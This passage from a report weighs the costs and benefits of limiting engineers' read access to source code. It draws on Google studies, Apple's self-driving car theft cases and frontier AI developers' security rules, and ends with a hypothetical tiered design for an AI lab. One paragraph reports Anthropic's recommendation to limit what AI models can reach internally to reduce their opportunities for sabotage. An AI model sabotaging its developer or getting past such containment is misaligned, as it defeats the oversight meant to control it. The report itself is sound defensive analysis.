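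The share of searches that involved unfamiliar code was highest, at 53%, when developers wanted to learn how to use something. It was 32% when they wanted to understand how code worked. A team that closes a library to the engineers who build with it should therefore expect many questions unless it writes good documentation.

The sample was small, and the researchers chose developers they knew. Stolee, Welp and colleagues (2025), in *10 Years Later*, repeated the study using two and a half years of logs, up to mid-2024, from a tool with more than 100,000 users per quarter. Users averaged about seven queries per workday, with a median of three. These figures include people who hardly ever wrote code, so the drop from 12 in the first study doesn't show that search had become less important.

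Stolee and colleagues also collected 1,945 survey responses in 2022 and early 2023. In the main survey, 37% of 1,286 respondents wanted to read and understand code, 28% needed an example, 18% were looking for a specific location, and 9% wanted to know why something was failing or what a change would affect.

A smaller survey asked people what kind of example would help. Of 57 respondents, 39 wanted to see real production code that used the function, 25 wanted a standalone example like those in a tutorial, and 12 of the 57 chose both. Most also wanted to see the most common way to do the task, which a library's owners could publish. Written examples could replace some of the access that a read limit removes, but many engineers would still want to see how working products use the code.

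Code searches per person stayed flat from 2022 to 2024, even as AI assistants spread. Stolee and colleagues conclude that AI had not reduced the need for code search, "at least, not yet". Their logs end before agents began writing much of the code. At a company where agents now do most of the reading too, how much a read limit reduces productivity depends more on how it affects the agents than on how it affects people.

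### Companies that merged their repositories

Outside Google, there are many opinions about monorepos but few measurements. Brito and colleagues found only two academic papers for their 2018 review, both about Google. The blog posts and other sources they reviewed listed simpler dependencies, easier refactoring and better coordination as benefits, and complexity, slow builds and the cost of tools as drawbacks. The review's list of challenges does not include the risk of letting everyone read everything. *Runnable Directories* (Ghasemnezhad, KaPatel and colleagues, 2025) does mention that permissions are harder to manage in a monorepo, but it proposes a new way to organize code and reports no measurements.

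Block's *From Polyrepo Fragmentation to Monorepo Leverage* is the most detailed recent account of a move to a single repository. The payments company moved about 450 repositories for its Cash App product into one. Before the move, changing a core library could take days of coordination across dozens of repositories, and automated tests could take an hour. Afterwards, an engineer could make such a change and see the test results in ten minutes.

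Block can't attribute all of the improvement to the monorepo, because it made teams clean up their code first. A project could join only once its automated builds and tests took less than ten minutes, and some builds went from 30 minutes to 10 during this cleanup. A few of the largest and most complex projects, including Cash App's original main program, never joined. Block doesn't report that its engineers gained permission to read anything new, so the improvement may have nothing to do with read access.

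FloQast's *From Chaos to Clarity* (2025) gives a similarly enthusiastic account of merging more than 2,000 repositories into a handful, but companies whose repository mergers went badly have less reason to write about them.

Comparisons across many companies have had mixed results. Faros AI's *Monorepo vs Polyrepo* examined 320 teams over a year and found that the median proposed change took 19 hours to get through the process in monorepos and 2 hours in separate repositories. Faros AI cautions that this doesn't mean monorepos are inherently slower. The changes may also have differed in size, since work that takes one large change in a monorepo can take several small ones in separate repositories.

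Jellyfish's *AI Coding Tools Not Paying Off?* is more relevant to AI developers. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work, analyzed 3.8 million proposed changes at 321 customers between January and August 2025. It grouped companies by how many repositories they used each week per engineer, then compared the number of merged changes with the use of AI coding tools. Going from no use to full use corresponded to about four times as many merged changes per engineer at companies with relatively few repositories per engineer, and about twice as many at companies with more. At companies with the most, the relationship was slightly negative.

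Jellyfish suggests that AI tools work better when they can easily find the code they need. If that is right, read limits could slow development more as companies rely more on AI, because an agent that cannot read a directory also loses context. But these are correlations, and companies with few repositories may differ in many other ways. Jellyfish also counted repositories without recording who could read them, so an agent with access to all of a company's separate repositories might do just as well as one in a monorepo.

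### An experiment that changed who could read code

Hardly any research isolates the effect of read access. In one of the closest experiments, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015, *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*) recruited 733 people through TopCoder, a platform for programming contests. The contestants had two weeks to write a program that annotated genetic sequences quickly and accurately, a problem from Harvard Medical School. An automated system scored every submission.

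The researchers divided contestants of similar skill at random among three groups of about 244. In the open group, contestants could read one another's submissions immediately. In the closed group, contestants saw only one another's scores and ranks. The mixed group followed the closed rules for the first week and the open rules for the second.

| Result | Open | Mixed | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
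| Contestants who submitted code | 33 | 43 | 46 |
| Submissions | 99 | 236 | 319 |
| Distinct approaches | 19 | 25 | 27 |
| Best final score | 100 | 83 | 71 |
| Median final score | 11 | 24 | 13 |

The open group produced the best program with less work. Of its 33 active contestants, 30 read other people's code, looking at an average of 34 submissions each, and the group soon converged on the most promising approaches. Active contestants in the closed group reported working longer (14.1 hours, compared with 10.0 in the open group) and tried more approaches, many of them unsuccessful. However, the open group's median score was slightly below the closed group's.

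The design has two weaknesses. First, there was only one group of each kind, so a second trial might have gone differently if, for example, a single brilliant submission in the open group had lifted everyone who copied it. Second, the groups were paid differently. In the closed group, the five best contestants shared the whole prize each week. In the open group, half of the prize went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that openness generally produces better solutions. They think the general result is a trade-off, in which people who can read one another's unfinished work reuse more of it but have less incentive to produce their own and explore fewer alternatives.

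Only part of this applies to an AI developer. All the contestants were working on the same problem, so a need-to-know rule would normally have let them read one another's code. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about closing training code to engineers who work on billing. It is better evidence about dividing a single research team, for example by preventing two groups of pretraining researchers from seeing each other's methods. The open group's best score suggests that such a division could hurt the team's results.

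The loss of effort in the open group probably generalizes less well to employees of an AI developer. Contestants who revealed a good idea risked losing a prize to someone who improved on it, whereas employees receive a salary whether or not a colleague reuses their code. Researchers still compete for credit and promotion, so some of the effect might remain.

The closed group's variety could also be useful. A company that doesn't yet know which method will work may want two teams to explore separately at first and read each other's code later, as the mixed group did. The mixed group had the highest median score of the three, but this is only weak evidence because there was one trial.

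### Estimating the cost from a company's own logs

If a company's servers record who reads each file, it can count how many past views a proposed boundary would have blocked, instead of relying on Google's figures. Jaspan and colleagues did much the same for product areas.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that over a year people who would lose access to `recipes` opened its files 300 times, and that each blocked view would have meant waiting half an hour for a colleague. Closing the directory would have added 150 hours of waiting, less than a tenth of one engineer's working year. If the same people had opened a common library 200,000 times, closing it would have added 100,000 hours at the same rate, the yearly working time of about 50 engineers. Such a difference between the two directories is plausible, and an average for the whole codebase would not show it.

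Such a count would include some unneeded views, such as those made out of curiosity or by a thief. To identify these, the company could ask a sample of readers why they were opening a file, as Sadowski and colleagues did with their browser extension. The count would also miss some harms of closing a directory, such as a bug that an engineer never traced because its cause was in that directory. To measure those, the company would have to close the directory to a random half of its teams for a few months and compare how long each half took to finish similar work.

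## Apple's compartmentalized teams

Apple is the best-known large technology company that shares information internally on a need-to-know basis. It tells most employees nothing about an unreleased product and decides person by person who may learn more. The most detailed public evidence of this practice comes from criminal cases against three engineers on its self-driving car project, code-named Titan. Apple had admitted all three to the project, so their cases show how well a compartment protects against the people inside it.

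### Admission to the car project

Apple calls admission to a secret project "disclosure". An FBI agent's affidavit in *United States of America v. Xiaolang Zhang* (Proudfoot, 2018) describes the procedure. Someone already on the project had to sponsor the newcomer and give a business reason in an internal software tool. An administrator then approved or refused the request, and Apple kept a record of every disclosure. At in-person secrecy training, Apple told new members to keep project information from their families and from colleagues who weren't disclosed.

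Disclosed employees could discuss the project, but they had to request access separately to its databases, which held technical documents, unless Apple had designated them "core employees". Core employees could also enter the building where the team worked. According to the criminal complaint against a second engineer, Jizhong Chen, quoted by Business Insider, only disclosed employees knew the project existed, even within Apple.

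| Group | Approximate number | Share of Apple's employees |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed on the project, 2018 | 5,000 | 3.7% |
| Able to open at least one project database, 2018 | 2,700 | 2.0% |
| Core employees, January 2019 | 1,200 | 0.9% |

The percentages make the group look more exclusive than it was, because Apple's total includes its retail staff. The group's 2,700 people slightly outnumbered the engineers in an average Google product area, which had about 2,300 in 2016. Apple's rule for the car project was therefore closer to restricting code by product area than to giving each engineer only the files a task requires.

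### What the cases show about source code

Much less is public about Apple's repositories than about its secrecy in general. The affidavit does not name the databases, and it mentions schematics, manuals and reports but no code. The best evidence on code is the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of a third engineer, *United States of America v. Weibao Wang* (2023).

Wang joined the project in March 2016, on a team that worked on algorithms for annotating, or labeling, real-world objects. According to the indictment, agents who searched his home in June 2018 found the project's entire source code, as it stood around the time he left Apple that April. The charges also list the motion planner and the behavior planner, which determine what a self-driving car should do next.

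According to the indictment, Apple gave Wang broad access because of his role. It doesn't allege that he broke into anything or used a colleague's account. If the indictment is accurate, Apple kept the code from nearly everyone in the company but let an annotation engineer read all of it. A narrower rule inside the project would probably have denied him access to the planners. His case is therefore better evidence for segmentation than Levandowski's. It is still only an allegation, because Wang flew to China on the night of the search. He was still there in November 2026, according to *AirDrop偷走機密 蘋果造車洩密案* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the three cases.

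### Xiaolang Zhang

Zhang designed and tested circuit boards for the car. On April 30, 2018, at the end of his paternity leave, he told his supervisor he was resigning to be near his sick mother in China. He then said he would be working for XMotors, a Chinese company developing electric and self-driving cars. The supervisor found him evasive and called Apple's security staff, who immediately disabled his access.

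Apple began checking his activity the next day. He had generated 3,390 rows of activity in one database on April 28 and 29, more than twice as many as in the nine months from July 2017 to March 2018. Cameras had recorded him leaving the project's labs with a large box on the night of April 28. On May 2 he admitted sending data to his wife's laptop by AirDrop and taking two circuit boards and a server. The laptop held a folder of about 40 gigabytes, and Apple judged about 60% of the laptop's data "highly problematic".

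Prosecutors based the charge on one file, a 25-page set of circuit-board schematics that only certain disclosed employees could open. A circuit-board designer may well have needed that file. The defendant had also downloaded documents about the battery system and the suspension, and a rule limiting each engineer to files about their own component would probably have blocked his access to those.

The FBI arrested Zhang at San Jose airport in July 2018 as he was about to fly to China. He pleaded guilty in August 2022, as Hearing (2022) reported in *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee*. In February 2024 he received 120 days in prison and three years of supervised release, and agreed to pay Apple $146,984, according to the minutes in *United States v. Xiaolang Zhang* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). The judge granted prosecutors'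 request for a reduced sentence under a guideline that rewards help to investigators, so the short sentence is a poor measure of the harm. XMotors said it had received no Apple secrets from him, and Apple canceled the car three weeks after the sentencing.

### Jizhong Chen

Chen joined the project in June 2018 and was a core employee (Fortune, 2019). On January 11, 2019, a colleague saw him taking photographs with a wide-angle lens in the team's secure workspace and reported him. Apple's investigators found more than 100 photographs of his computer screen. He had also backed up his work computer, including about 2,000 files with manuals and schematics, to his own hard drive, according to the South China Morning Post.

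Chen told Apple that the copies were "insurance" in case he lost his job, but did not mention that he had applied to a Chinese self-driving car company. Agents arrested him the day before he was due to fly to China. He pleaded not guilty, and the case was still pending when NTD published *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2024). 林's 2026 account also reports the plea but gives no verdict.

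Photographing a screen leaves no download record, so Apple would probably have seen nothing unusual in its logs about those 100 images. Its software did display the user's name on the screen, and the name appeared in the photographs. If someone finds a photograph, the label helps prove who took it, but it doesn't stop anyone from taking one.

### How quickly Apple noticed

Apple found Zhang's copying within days, whereas Google took many months to find Levandowski's and Ding's. Much of the difference was due to what Zhang told his supervisor. Wang, by contrast, didn't tell Apple where he was going, though he had accepted a job with a Chinese company's US subsidiary in November 2017, more than four months before he resigned. He gave almost two weeks' notice and allegedly opened large amounts of sensitive material in his last days. Apple discovered this only in May, when it reviewed the databases'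 access logs after it had begun investigating Zhang.

As at Google, Apple's logs had recorded the evidence before anyone checked them. An automatic alert could have flagged Zhang on April 28 or 29, because his activity in that one database was about 300 times his usual daily rate.

### Why a smaller audience may not mean proportionally fewer thefts

Prosecutors charged three of the roughly 2,700 people who could open the databases, or about one in 900. If Apple had opened the databases to all 135,000 employees, there would surely have been far fewer cases than the 150 or so expected if everyone were equally likely to copy them. All three men had accepted or applied for jobs at companies developing self-driving cars, and most Apple store employees have no such offer.

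The people who work on a secret often have the best opportunity to sell it. Apple cut the number of readers by 98%, but it probably removed much less than 98% of the expected harm (*r* in the first section's inequality), because the people it shut out were less likely to steal the designs. If they had kept access, though, an intruder could have stolen the designs by taking over their accounts, so cutting the number of readers does more to reduce that risk.

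### The iPhone's boot code

In February 2018, someone posted on GitHub the source code of iBoot, the program that makes sure an iPhone starts only trusted software. According to Motherboard's *How a Low-Level Apple Employee Leaked Some of the iPhone's Most Sensitive* (2018), a low-level employee had taken the code from Apple's headquarters in 2016 and given it to five friends in the jailbreaking community, which removes Apple's restrictions from iPhones. The friends wanted it for security research and meant to keep it to themselves, but one of them passed it on, and it spread through private chats for about a year before it became public.

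One of the friends said the employee had taken "all sorts of Apple internal tools", and Motherboard saw screenshots of other code that never appeared on GitHub. A junior employee could apparently access some of the iPhone's most sensitive code and much else, which suggests that Apple's limits on code were looser in places than its reputation implies. However, Motherboard's anonymous sources didn't describe the employee's job, so he may have needed iBoot for his work.

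Apple responded that the security of its products does not depend on keeping source code secret, much as Microsoft said of its own code in 2020. The published version was about two years old. But one of the friends feared that other people could use the code to develop attacks on iPhones, and Apple had no way to recall the copies.

### Lawsuits since 2025

Apple's recent civil cases also mostly concern employees who had legitimate access. In 2025 it sued Di Liu, a senior design engineer on its Vision Pro headset who had left for Snap (Smith, 2025, *Apple is suing a former senior employee, alleging he stole trade secrets*). Apple alleged that in his final days he copied more than a dozen folders, containing thousands of files, to his personal cloud storage. The case ended in a settlement, according to 9to5Mac. Apple also sued Chen Shi, an engineer who had worked on sensors, and his new employer,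 the Chinese phone maker Oppo (PhoneArena, *Apple sues former employee for allegedly handing trade secrets to Oppo*).

In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, which is developing its own hardware, and two former Apple employees. Apple says that one of them, Chang Liu, kept a work laptop and used it to reach internal files after leaving. Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026) reports that Apple blames a "rare" bug that left his access working for weeks. If so, Apple's list of permitted readers was correct but didn't keep Liu out, because Apple's servers failed to apply a change to the list.

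Apple also alleges that OpenAI advised departing employees on how to avoid immediate removal during their notice period, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, which notes that the claims are unproven. Zhang lost his access within hours of naming his new employer, so an employee who wanted to keep copying files would have good reason to follow that advice. Apple accuses the other defendant, Tang Tan, who now runs OpenAI's hardware work, of asking job candidates about Apple's unreleased products. Limits on file access could not stop candidates from answering such questions.

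Stanford law professor Mark Lemley told Reuters that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is legal in California, but that using confidential documents they took would be a problem for OpenAI (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026). In November OpenAI filed a counterclaim alleging that Apple had obtained OpenAI's hardware information through employees who returned to Apple. Apple denies this.

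### The claimed benefits

Apple and US prosecutors present the disclosure system as a serious protection for trade secrets. It probably is one in court, because Apple could name everyone it had admitted, show who had sponsored each person, and give the business reason for admitting them.

Business Insider also credits the secrecy training with leading a colleague to report Chen. At Google, by contrast, a colleague scanned Ding's badge to make him appear to be at work. One colleague's report is weak evidence that the training works, though, and Zhang's case is evidence against it. Zhang said colleagues showed him a proprietary chip on the Saturday night he visited the labs during his leave. Employees may be less guarded around someone the company has already approved.

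### The claimed costs

Critics say Apple's secrecy makes teams duplicate work, delays the first time a product's parts run together, and deters AI researchers. The evidence for these claims is mostly testimony and reporting, not measurement.

The argument that compartmentalization leads Apple's engineers to duplicate work is largely an inference. Engineers can't reuse code from a project they don't know exists, and Google's surveys show how often engineers look for existing code when they can, but those surveys don't measure how much Apple's engineers build twice.

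There is more specific evidence that compartmentalization delayed integration. The journalist Fred Vogelstein reported in 2013 that engineers designing the first iPhone's electronics couldn't see its real software and tested their work with substitute code, while software engineers used a simulator in place of the hardware. Faults that appear only when the real parts meet would have surfaced late. Any resulting delays didn't stop the iPhone from becoming one of the most successful products in history.

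Secrecy also complicated hiring for the iPhone project. Scott Forstall, who led the phone's software, testified in 2012 that he could not tell the Apple engineers he was recruiting what they would work on. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said in 2015 that the strongest people don't want to join a closed, secretive workplace. Apple began letting its AI researchers publish the following year, which suggests that it took the problem seriously. But Bengio's complaint was mainly about taking part in the wider scientific community, and a company can let researchers publish some results while still restricting which internal code they read.

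### Apple as a model for an AI developer

Apple has to keep much of a new phone's design secret only until launch, when competitors can buy the phone and take it apart. Its engineers can speak more freely after that. A released AI model reveals much less about how its developer trained it, and training recipes and data filters can stay valuable through several releases. An AI developer would therefore have to keep its teams compartmentalized, and accept the drawbacks, for longer.

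Hardware is also easier to divide. A team can design a battery from a written specification of its size, voltage and connectors. Engineers training a model often can't write such a specification in advance, because a run may fail due to the data, the settings, the cluster software or a combination of them. Substitute code of the kind Vogelstein describes would be a poor stand-in for a training recipe whose effects appear only at full scale.

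The most important difference between Apple and an AI developer is size. Apple's disclosure system mainly separated 5,000 people from 130,000 others, many of whom had no connection with cars. An AI developer with a few thousand employees, most of them working on the same family of models, could adopt the whole procedure and still admit nearly everyone. It would get more protection from dividing the project itself, as OpenAI has begun to do with some of its work. Wang's indictment suggests that Apple had not divided the car's source code in this way.

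## Access tiers and separate enclaves at frontier AI developers

OpenAI seems to be the only leading AI developer reliably reported to limit which of its own researchers can read particular code. Other developers' published rules mostly protect model weights.

### OpenAI's tents

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people close to OpenAI, that the company had adopted "information tenting". An employee can see a project's material only after being "read in" to it, much as Apple does with secret products. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), tenting restricted teams' access to each other's code, data and even conversations. OpenAI used it while developing o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. McKay adds in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only staff cleared for o1 could discuss it in shared parts of the office.

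Under the first version of OpenAI's tenting, "you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. OpenAI later began to give people access only to what they needed. Tenting also slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together, and City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* mentions frustrated staff. All of this comes from unnamed people in one newspaper article, and nobody has published a measurement of the delay.

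The article also described computers that never connect to the internet and a rule that internal systems may not connect to it without explicit approval. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* says the rule is meant to protect model weights. Summaries of the article differ on how much was offline. SiliconANGLE mentions parts of the infrastructure, while City AM says whole projects were developed offline. SiliconANGLE's version is more plausible, because a large research team would struggle to work without any connection. Taking a computer offline makes it harder to send code out of the company but does not limit which employees can read it.

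OpenAI's later announcements are mainly about containing its models. In 2026 it introduced isolated testing environments for more capable models and began monitoring every use of its Astra model as an agent, according to *OpenAI tightens controls*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. At least some of its code was still on GitHub that September, when outside researchers accessed it. It is unclear whether any of that code belonged to a tented project.

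### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic has published much more, nearly all of it about weights. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes ASL-3, the security standard the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic had proposed this arrangement for critical production systems in *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023).

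The ASL-3 measures for code limit how it can be changed. Some changes need extra reviewers, engineers must sign their commits cryptographically, and designated teams own the most important paths. As with GitHub's code owners, none of this stops anyone from reading a file. Anthropic says it protects other intellectual property under a broader security program, which the report does not describe.

As one of its ASL-3 measures, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. This helps protect weights because a thief would have to move several terabytes, but it would do little for code. At a limit of one megabyte per second, for example, two terabytes of weights would take 23 days to copy, which gives the company time to notice. The 50 files in the example company's `recipes` directory, at 10 kilobytes each, would take half a second.

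Anthropic's closest approach to a rule about reading code is a set of non-binding plans from October 2024, which its policy page still lists (Anthropic, 2026). The plans called for several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role to govern access to sensitive material "including training techniques and hyperparameters". The ASL-3 report mentions role-based access and least privilege, but only as protection for weights and critical systems, so it is unclear whether Anthropic carried out this part of the plans.

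ASL-3 also leaves out the insiders who could do the most damage. It covers "basic" insiders, who have neither standing nor temporary access to systems that process weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it, counts as "sophisticated" and is out of scope. The distinction depends on a person's permissions, not skill. Chloe, who trains models, would almost certainly count as sophisticated. Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025, the month it introduced the standard. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

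### Anthropic's changes in 2026

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten controls that protect weights. One, approval by a second employee, now covered weights "and other sensitive resources", which could include training code. Another separates environments of different sensitivity, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the next. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report lists the same ten controls and still leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which.

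Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, which left fewer accounts that an intruder could usefully steal. It also blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and retired some shared internal services. To do this work, the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers out of model training. In a strictly tiered company, each of those people might have needed new permissions when they joined the work and lost them when they left.

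Anthropic has also tested how much productivity it would lose under much stronger isolation. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a plan for a small mock research environment with isolated networks and a few controlled remote connections, which the company called "green lines". In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October 19, according to its roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the lost productivity. It planned to run finished models in isolated environments soon. It has not published the measurements, which would be more useful to other AI developers than surveys from Google.

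Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry, saying that once AI can automate AI research, developers would probably need compartments, controls or monitoring strong enough to restrain even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. The main aim is to stop insiders from misusing or altering a model. The policy also recommends limiting what AI models can reach inside a company, to reduce their opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations if its competitors don't.

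### RAND's levels and the other developers

Many of these policies refer to the five security levels in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Insiders and criminal syndicates first appear at level 3. RAND advised developers to keep all copies of their weights on a few closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people authorized to access them, and set up a program against insider threats.

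By this scale, a standard that leaves out employees with access to weights falls short of level 3 on insiders. But the scale measures protection against weight theft, so a company could reach a high level and still let every engineer read its training recipes. RAND's 2026 guide to algorithmic insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, addresses that gap but leaves the level of protection to each company.

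Google DeepMind adopted RAND's scale in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which also focuses on the theft of weights. The framework recommends higher levels for more dangerous capabilities, up to level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, would restrict a high-risk model to a core research team and a critical-risk model to a small number of experts. This is a form of need-to-know, but it applies to the model rather than to source code. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI said it protected "critical model information", a phrase that could include code, from motivated thieves who don't work for a state.

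| Developer and rule | Weights | Reading code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tenting | Probably, as part of a project | Yes, by project |
| OpenAI's rule on internet connections | Yes | No limit on staff |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 | Yes | No limit described |
| Anthropic's October 2024 plans | Yes | Training techniques and settings, non-binding |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Yes | No limit described |
| Meta's framework | Yes, for dangerous models | No limit described |
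| xAI's framework | Yes | Unclear |

The right-hand column includes only public information. A company may have strict rules about its training code but see no reason to describe them to the people it wants to keep out.

### Four tiers for a laboratory of 2,000 people

No developer has published a full design, so the one below is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose the example company grows into a laboratory with 2,000 employees, of whom 1,200 write code. It sorts its code into tiers that roughly follow the earlier ranking by sensitivity.

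| Tier | Contents | People who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Product and general tools | `website`, `payments`, shared libraries, office software | 1,200 |
| 2. Training infrastructure | `trainer`, cluster software, chip-level kernels | 300 |
| 3. Model code and recipes | `recipes`, model architecture, data filters, reinforcement-learning environments, records of past runs | 120 |
| 4. Weight store | Finished models and checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Nobody by default; 12 may request entry |

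The laboratory keeps tier 1 as a monorepo that all 1,200 can read. This is looser than strict need-to-know, under which Ben could not read `payments`, but product code is the least sensitive and engineers gain a lot from searching it. Passwords and customers' data stay out of the repository.

Tier 2 has its own Git repository because Git can enforce read limits only on whole repositories. Tier 3 has three repositories, for pretraining (50 readers), data (30) and reinforcement learning (40). The pretraining repository includes the model architecture. A single repository would repeat OpenAI's early problem, because anyone who needed one data filter could also read every recipe.

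Everyone in tier 3 can read tier 1, and 90 of the 120, including Chloe, can also read tier 2. Ben is one of the 210 people in tier 2 who can't read any recipes.

Tier 3 is an enclave with its own accounts, servers and search index, and no outgoing connections by default. Engineers work there through a remote desktop, so the files never reach their laptops. They can still photograph the screen, as Jizhong Chen did at Apple.

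Under this design, a thief who steals an account at random has at most a 4% chance of being able to open any one tier 3 repository. As with Apple's car project, though, the expected loss from theft falls by much less than the number of readers does.

The 12 people who may request entry to tier 4 maintain the weight store. Everyone else uses the weights through programs. Chloe can start a training run from a checkpoint, and Ada can send a question to a finished model, but neither can copy the weights.

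### Building against hidden code

Ben's `trainer` is useless without a recipe, and he can't read any recipes. Four methods would let him, or someone like Ada, work with code from a higher tier.

| Method | What the engineer receives | What the engineer can still learn | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Answers over the network | How the hidden code behaves on chosen inputs | Products that use a model |
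| Compiled package | A program file to run | Names, fixed values and, with effort, much of the logic | Kernels and other tier 2 code |
| Stand-in | Substitute code with the same interface | What the interface asks for | Everyday tests |
| Remote build | The result of a test on a server | Whatever the result reveals | Final tests with the real recipe |

Compiled packages protect code less than they seem to. Much AI research code is in Python, which companies normally distribute as readable source. Converting it to Python's intermediate format adds little protection, because free tools can turn most of it back into source. Machine code from a language such as C++ is much harder to read, but anyone with the file can still run it in a debugger and inspect the values it uses. That may be acceptable for a kernel, but a training recipe consists largely of such values, so the laboratory should never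 put one in a package that runs on Ben's machine.

For recipes it combines a stand-in with remote builds. The two teams agree on a stable interface, which lists what `trainer` may ask a recipe for:

```
# trainer/recipe_api.py (tier 2)
class Recipe:
    def build_model(self): ...
    def next_batch(self, step): ...
    def settings(self, step): ...

# trainer/fake_recipe.py (tier 2)
class FakeRecipe(Recipe):
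    def settings(self, step):
        return {"learning_rate": 0.001}   # from a textbook
    # tiny public model and text omitted
```

The interface has to be general. If it had a function called `skip_layers_after_warmup`, Ben would learn the method from its name.

Suppose he wants `trainer` to load text faster:

1. He edits the loader and tests it with `FakeRecipe`, which trains a tiny model on public text in a few minutes.
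2. A colleague in tier 2 reviews the change, and Ben commits it.
3. A build server in tier 3 fetches the commit, combines it with a real recipe and trains a small model for a few hundred steps.
4. The server tells Ben whether the test passed, how long it took and how much memory it used. If it failed, he also gets a shortened error report.

The review in step 2 protects the recipe as well as the code, because Ben's program runs in step 3 with the secret settings in its memory. A malicious version could print them, so the server returns only items on a fixed list. Even a "pass" or "fail" result can reveal a setting. Ben could make the loader crash whenever the learning rate is above a certain value, then change the value and try again. By halving the possible values with each test, he could find the right one among 1,000 in ten tests. A reviewer should notice a loader that checks the learning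 rate, and the server can flag anyone whose tests fail unusually often.

`FakeRecipe` can't reproduce faults that appear only at full scale, so Ben will find some of his mistakes days later, in someone else's training run.

### Moving changes between tiers

Ben can't change the interface and all the code that uses it in one atomic commit, because some of that code is in tier 3. If he wants `next_batch` to return text in a new format, he first makes `trainer` accept both formats, and Chloe's team then converts the recipes. A search program in tier 3 counts the recipes that still use the old format, and Ben removes support for that format once the count reaches zero. He sees only the count, which reveals little because he already knows that all the recipes use his interface.

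Code from lower tiers can enter tier 3 automatically, as a read-only copy, so the teams there get fixes without asking. The copy keeps its original list of readers, so the 30 people in tier 3 who can't read tier 2 can run `trainer` on the enclave's servers but can't read its source code. The copy also needs an integrity check, because any code that enters tier 3 may run there.

Moving code down requires more care. Suppose Chloe writes a general function for recovering from network errors and wants everyone in tier 2 to have it. She exports the current version without its history, since older versions may contain settings. A second person from tier 3 checks the names, comments and test data for clues about the recipe before the function enters `trainer`.

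Moving code to a more restricted tier protects only future versions. If the laboratory moves part of `trainer` to tier 3, up to 300 people may already have clones of the earlier versions.

### Logs and crash reports

When a program fails, it normally prints the chain of functions that were running, often with the lines of code and the values involved. If a real recipe triggers a fault in Ben's loader, the full report would show him part of the recipe:

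```
Full report, stored in tier 3
  recipes/run7.py, line 212, in mix_sources
      share = code_share * 1.8
  trainer/loader.py, line 88, in pack
      LengthError: expected 4096, got 4095

Version sent to Ben
  [hidden]
  trainer/loader.py, line 88, in pack
      LengthError
  Case 5521
```

The server includes only the type of error and the lines that come from files Ben can read in the shorter version. If it instead deleted anything that looked secret, it would miss a secret setting as soon as someone gave one a name it didn't recognize. Ben can give the case number to a colleague in tier 3, who can open the full report. A dump of the program's whole memory may contain the recipe and part of the weights, so it stays in the enclave.

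Some clues cannot be removed. Ben has to know how much memory a run uses and how many chips it occupies, and he can estimate the model's size from these. The laboratory either accepts this or moves more of the cluster staff into tier 3.

### An outage at 2 a.m.

One night the main training run stops. The cause could be the cluster (tier 2), the data (tier 3) or a damaged checkpoint (tier 4). If a $1 billion run lasts 100 days, every idle hour wastes about $417,000, so the laboratory keeps two people on call at all times. Tonight they are Ben, a cluster engineer, and one of the 90 people who can read both tier 2 and tier 3.

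1. Ben checks the chips and the network, which he can see in full. They are working.
2. He starts a program in the weight store that compares the latest checkpoint with its recorded hash. It reports that the file is intact.
3. He restarts the run from that checkpoint. Operating the run doesn't require permission to read the weights or the recipe.
4. The run stops again at the same step, which suggests a problem in the data. The second engineer opens the full report inside the enclave and finds a batch that is one token short.
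5. She tells Ben that the loader must handle short batches. He fixes it, she approves the fix, and the run continues.

In an open codebase, Ben might have found the short batch himself before waking anyone. Restricting his access prolonged the outage by perhaps half an hour, at a cost of about $200,000. The delay would be much longer if the second engineer were unavailable, or if the fault came from an interaction that neither engineer could recognize from half the evidence. In those cases, the laboratory can give Ben temporary access to tier 3. Afterwards, the two engineers write one account of the outage for tier 3 and a shorter one for everyone else.

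### Where the design leaks

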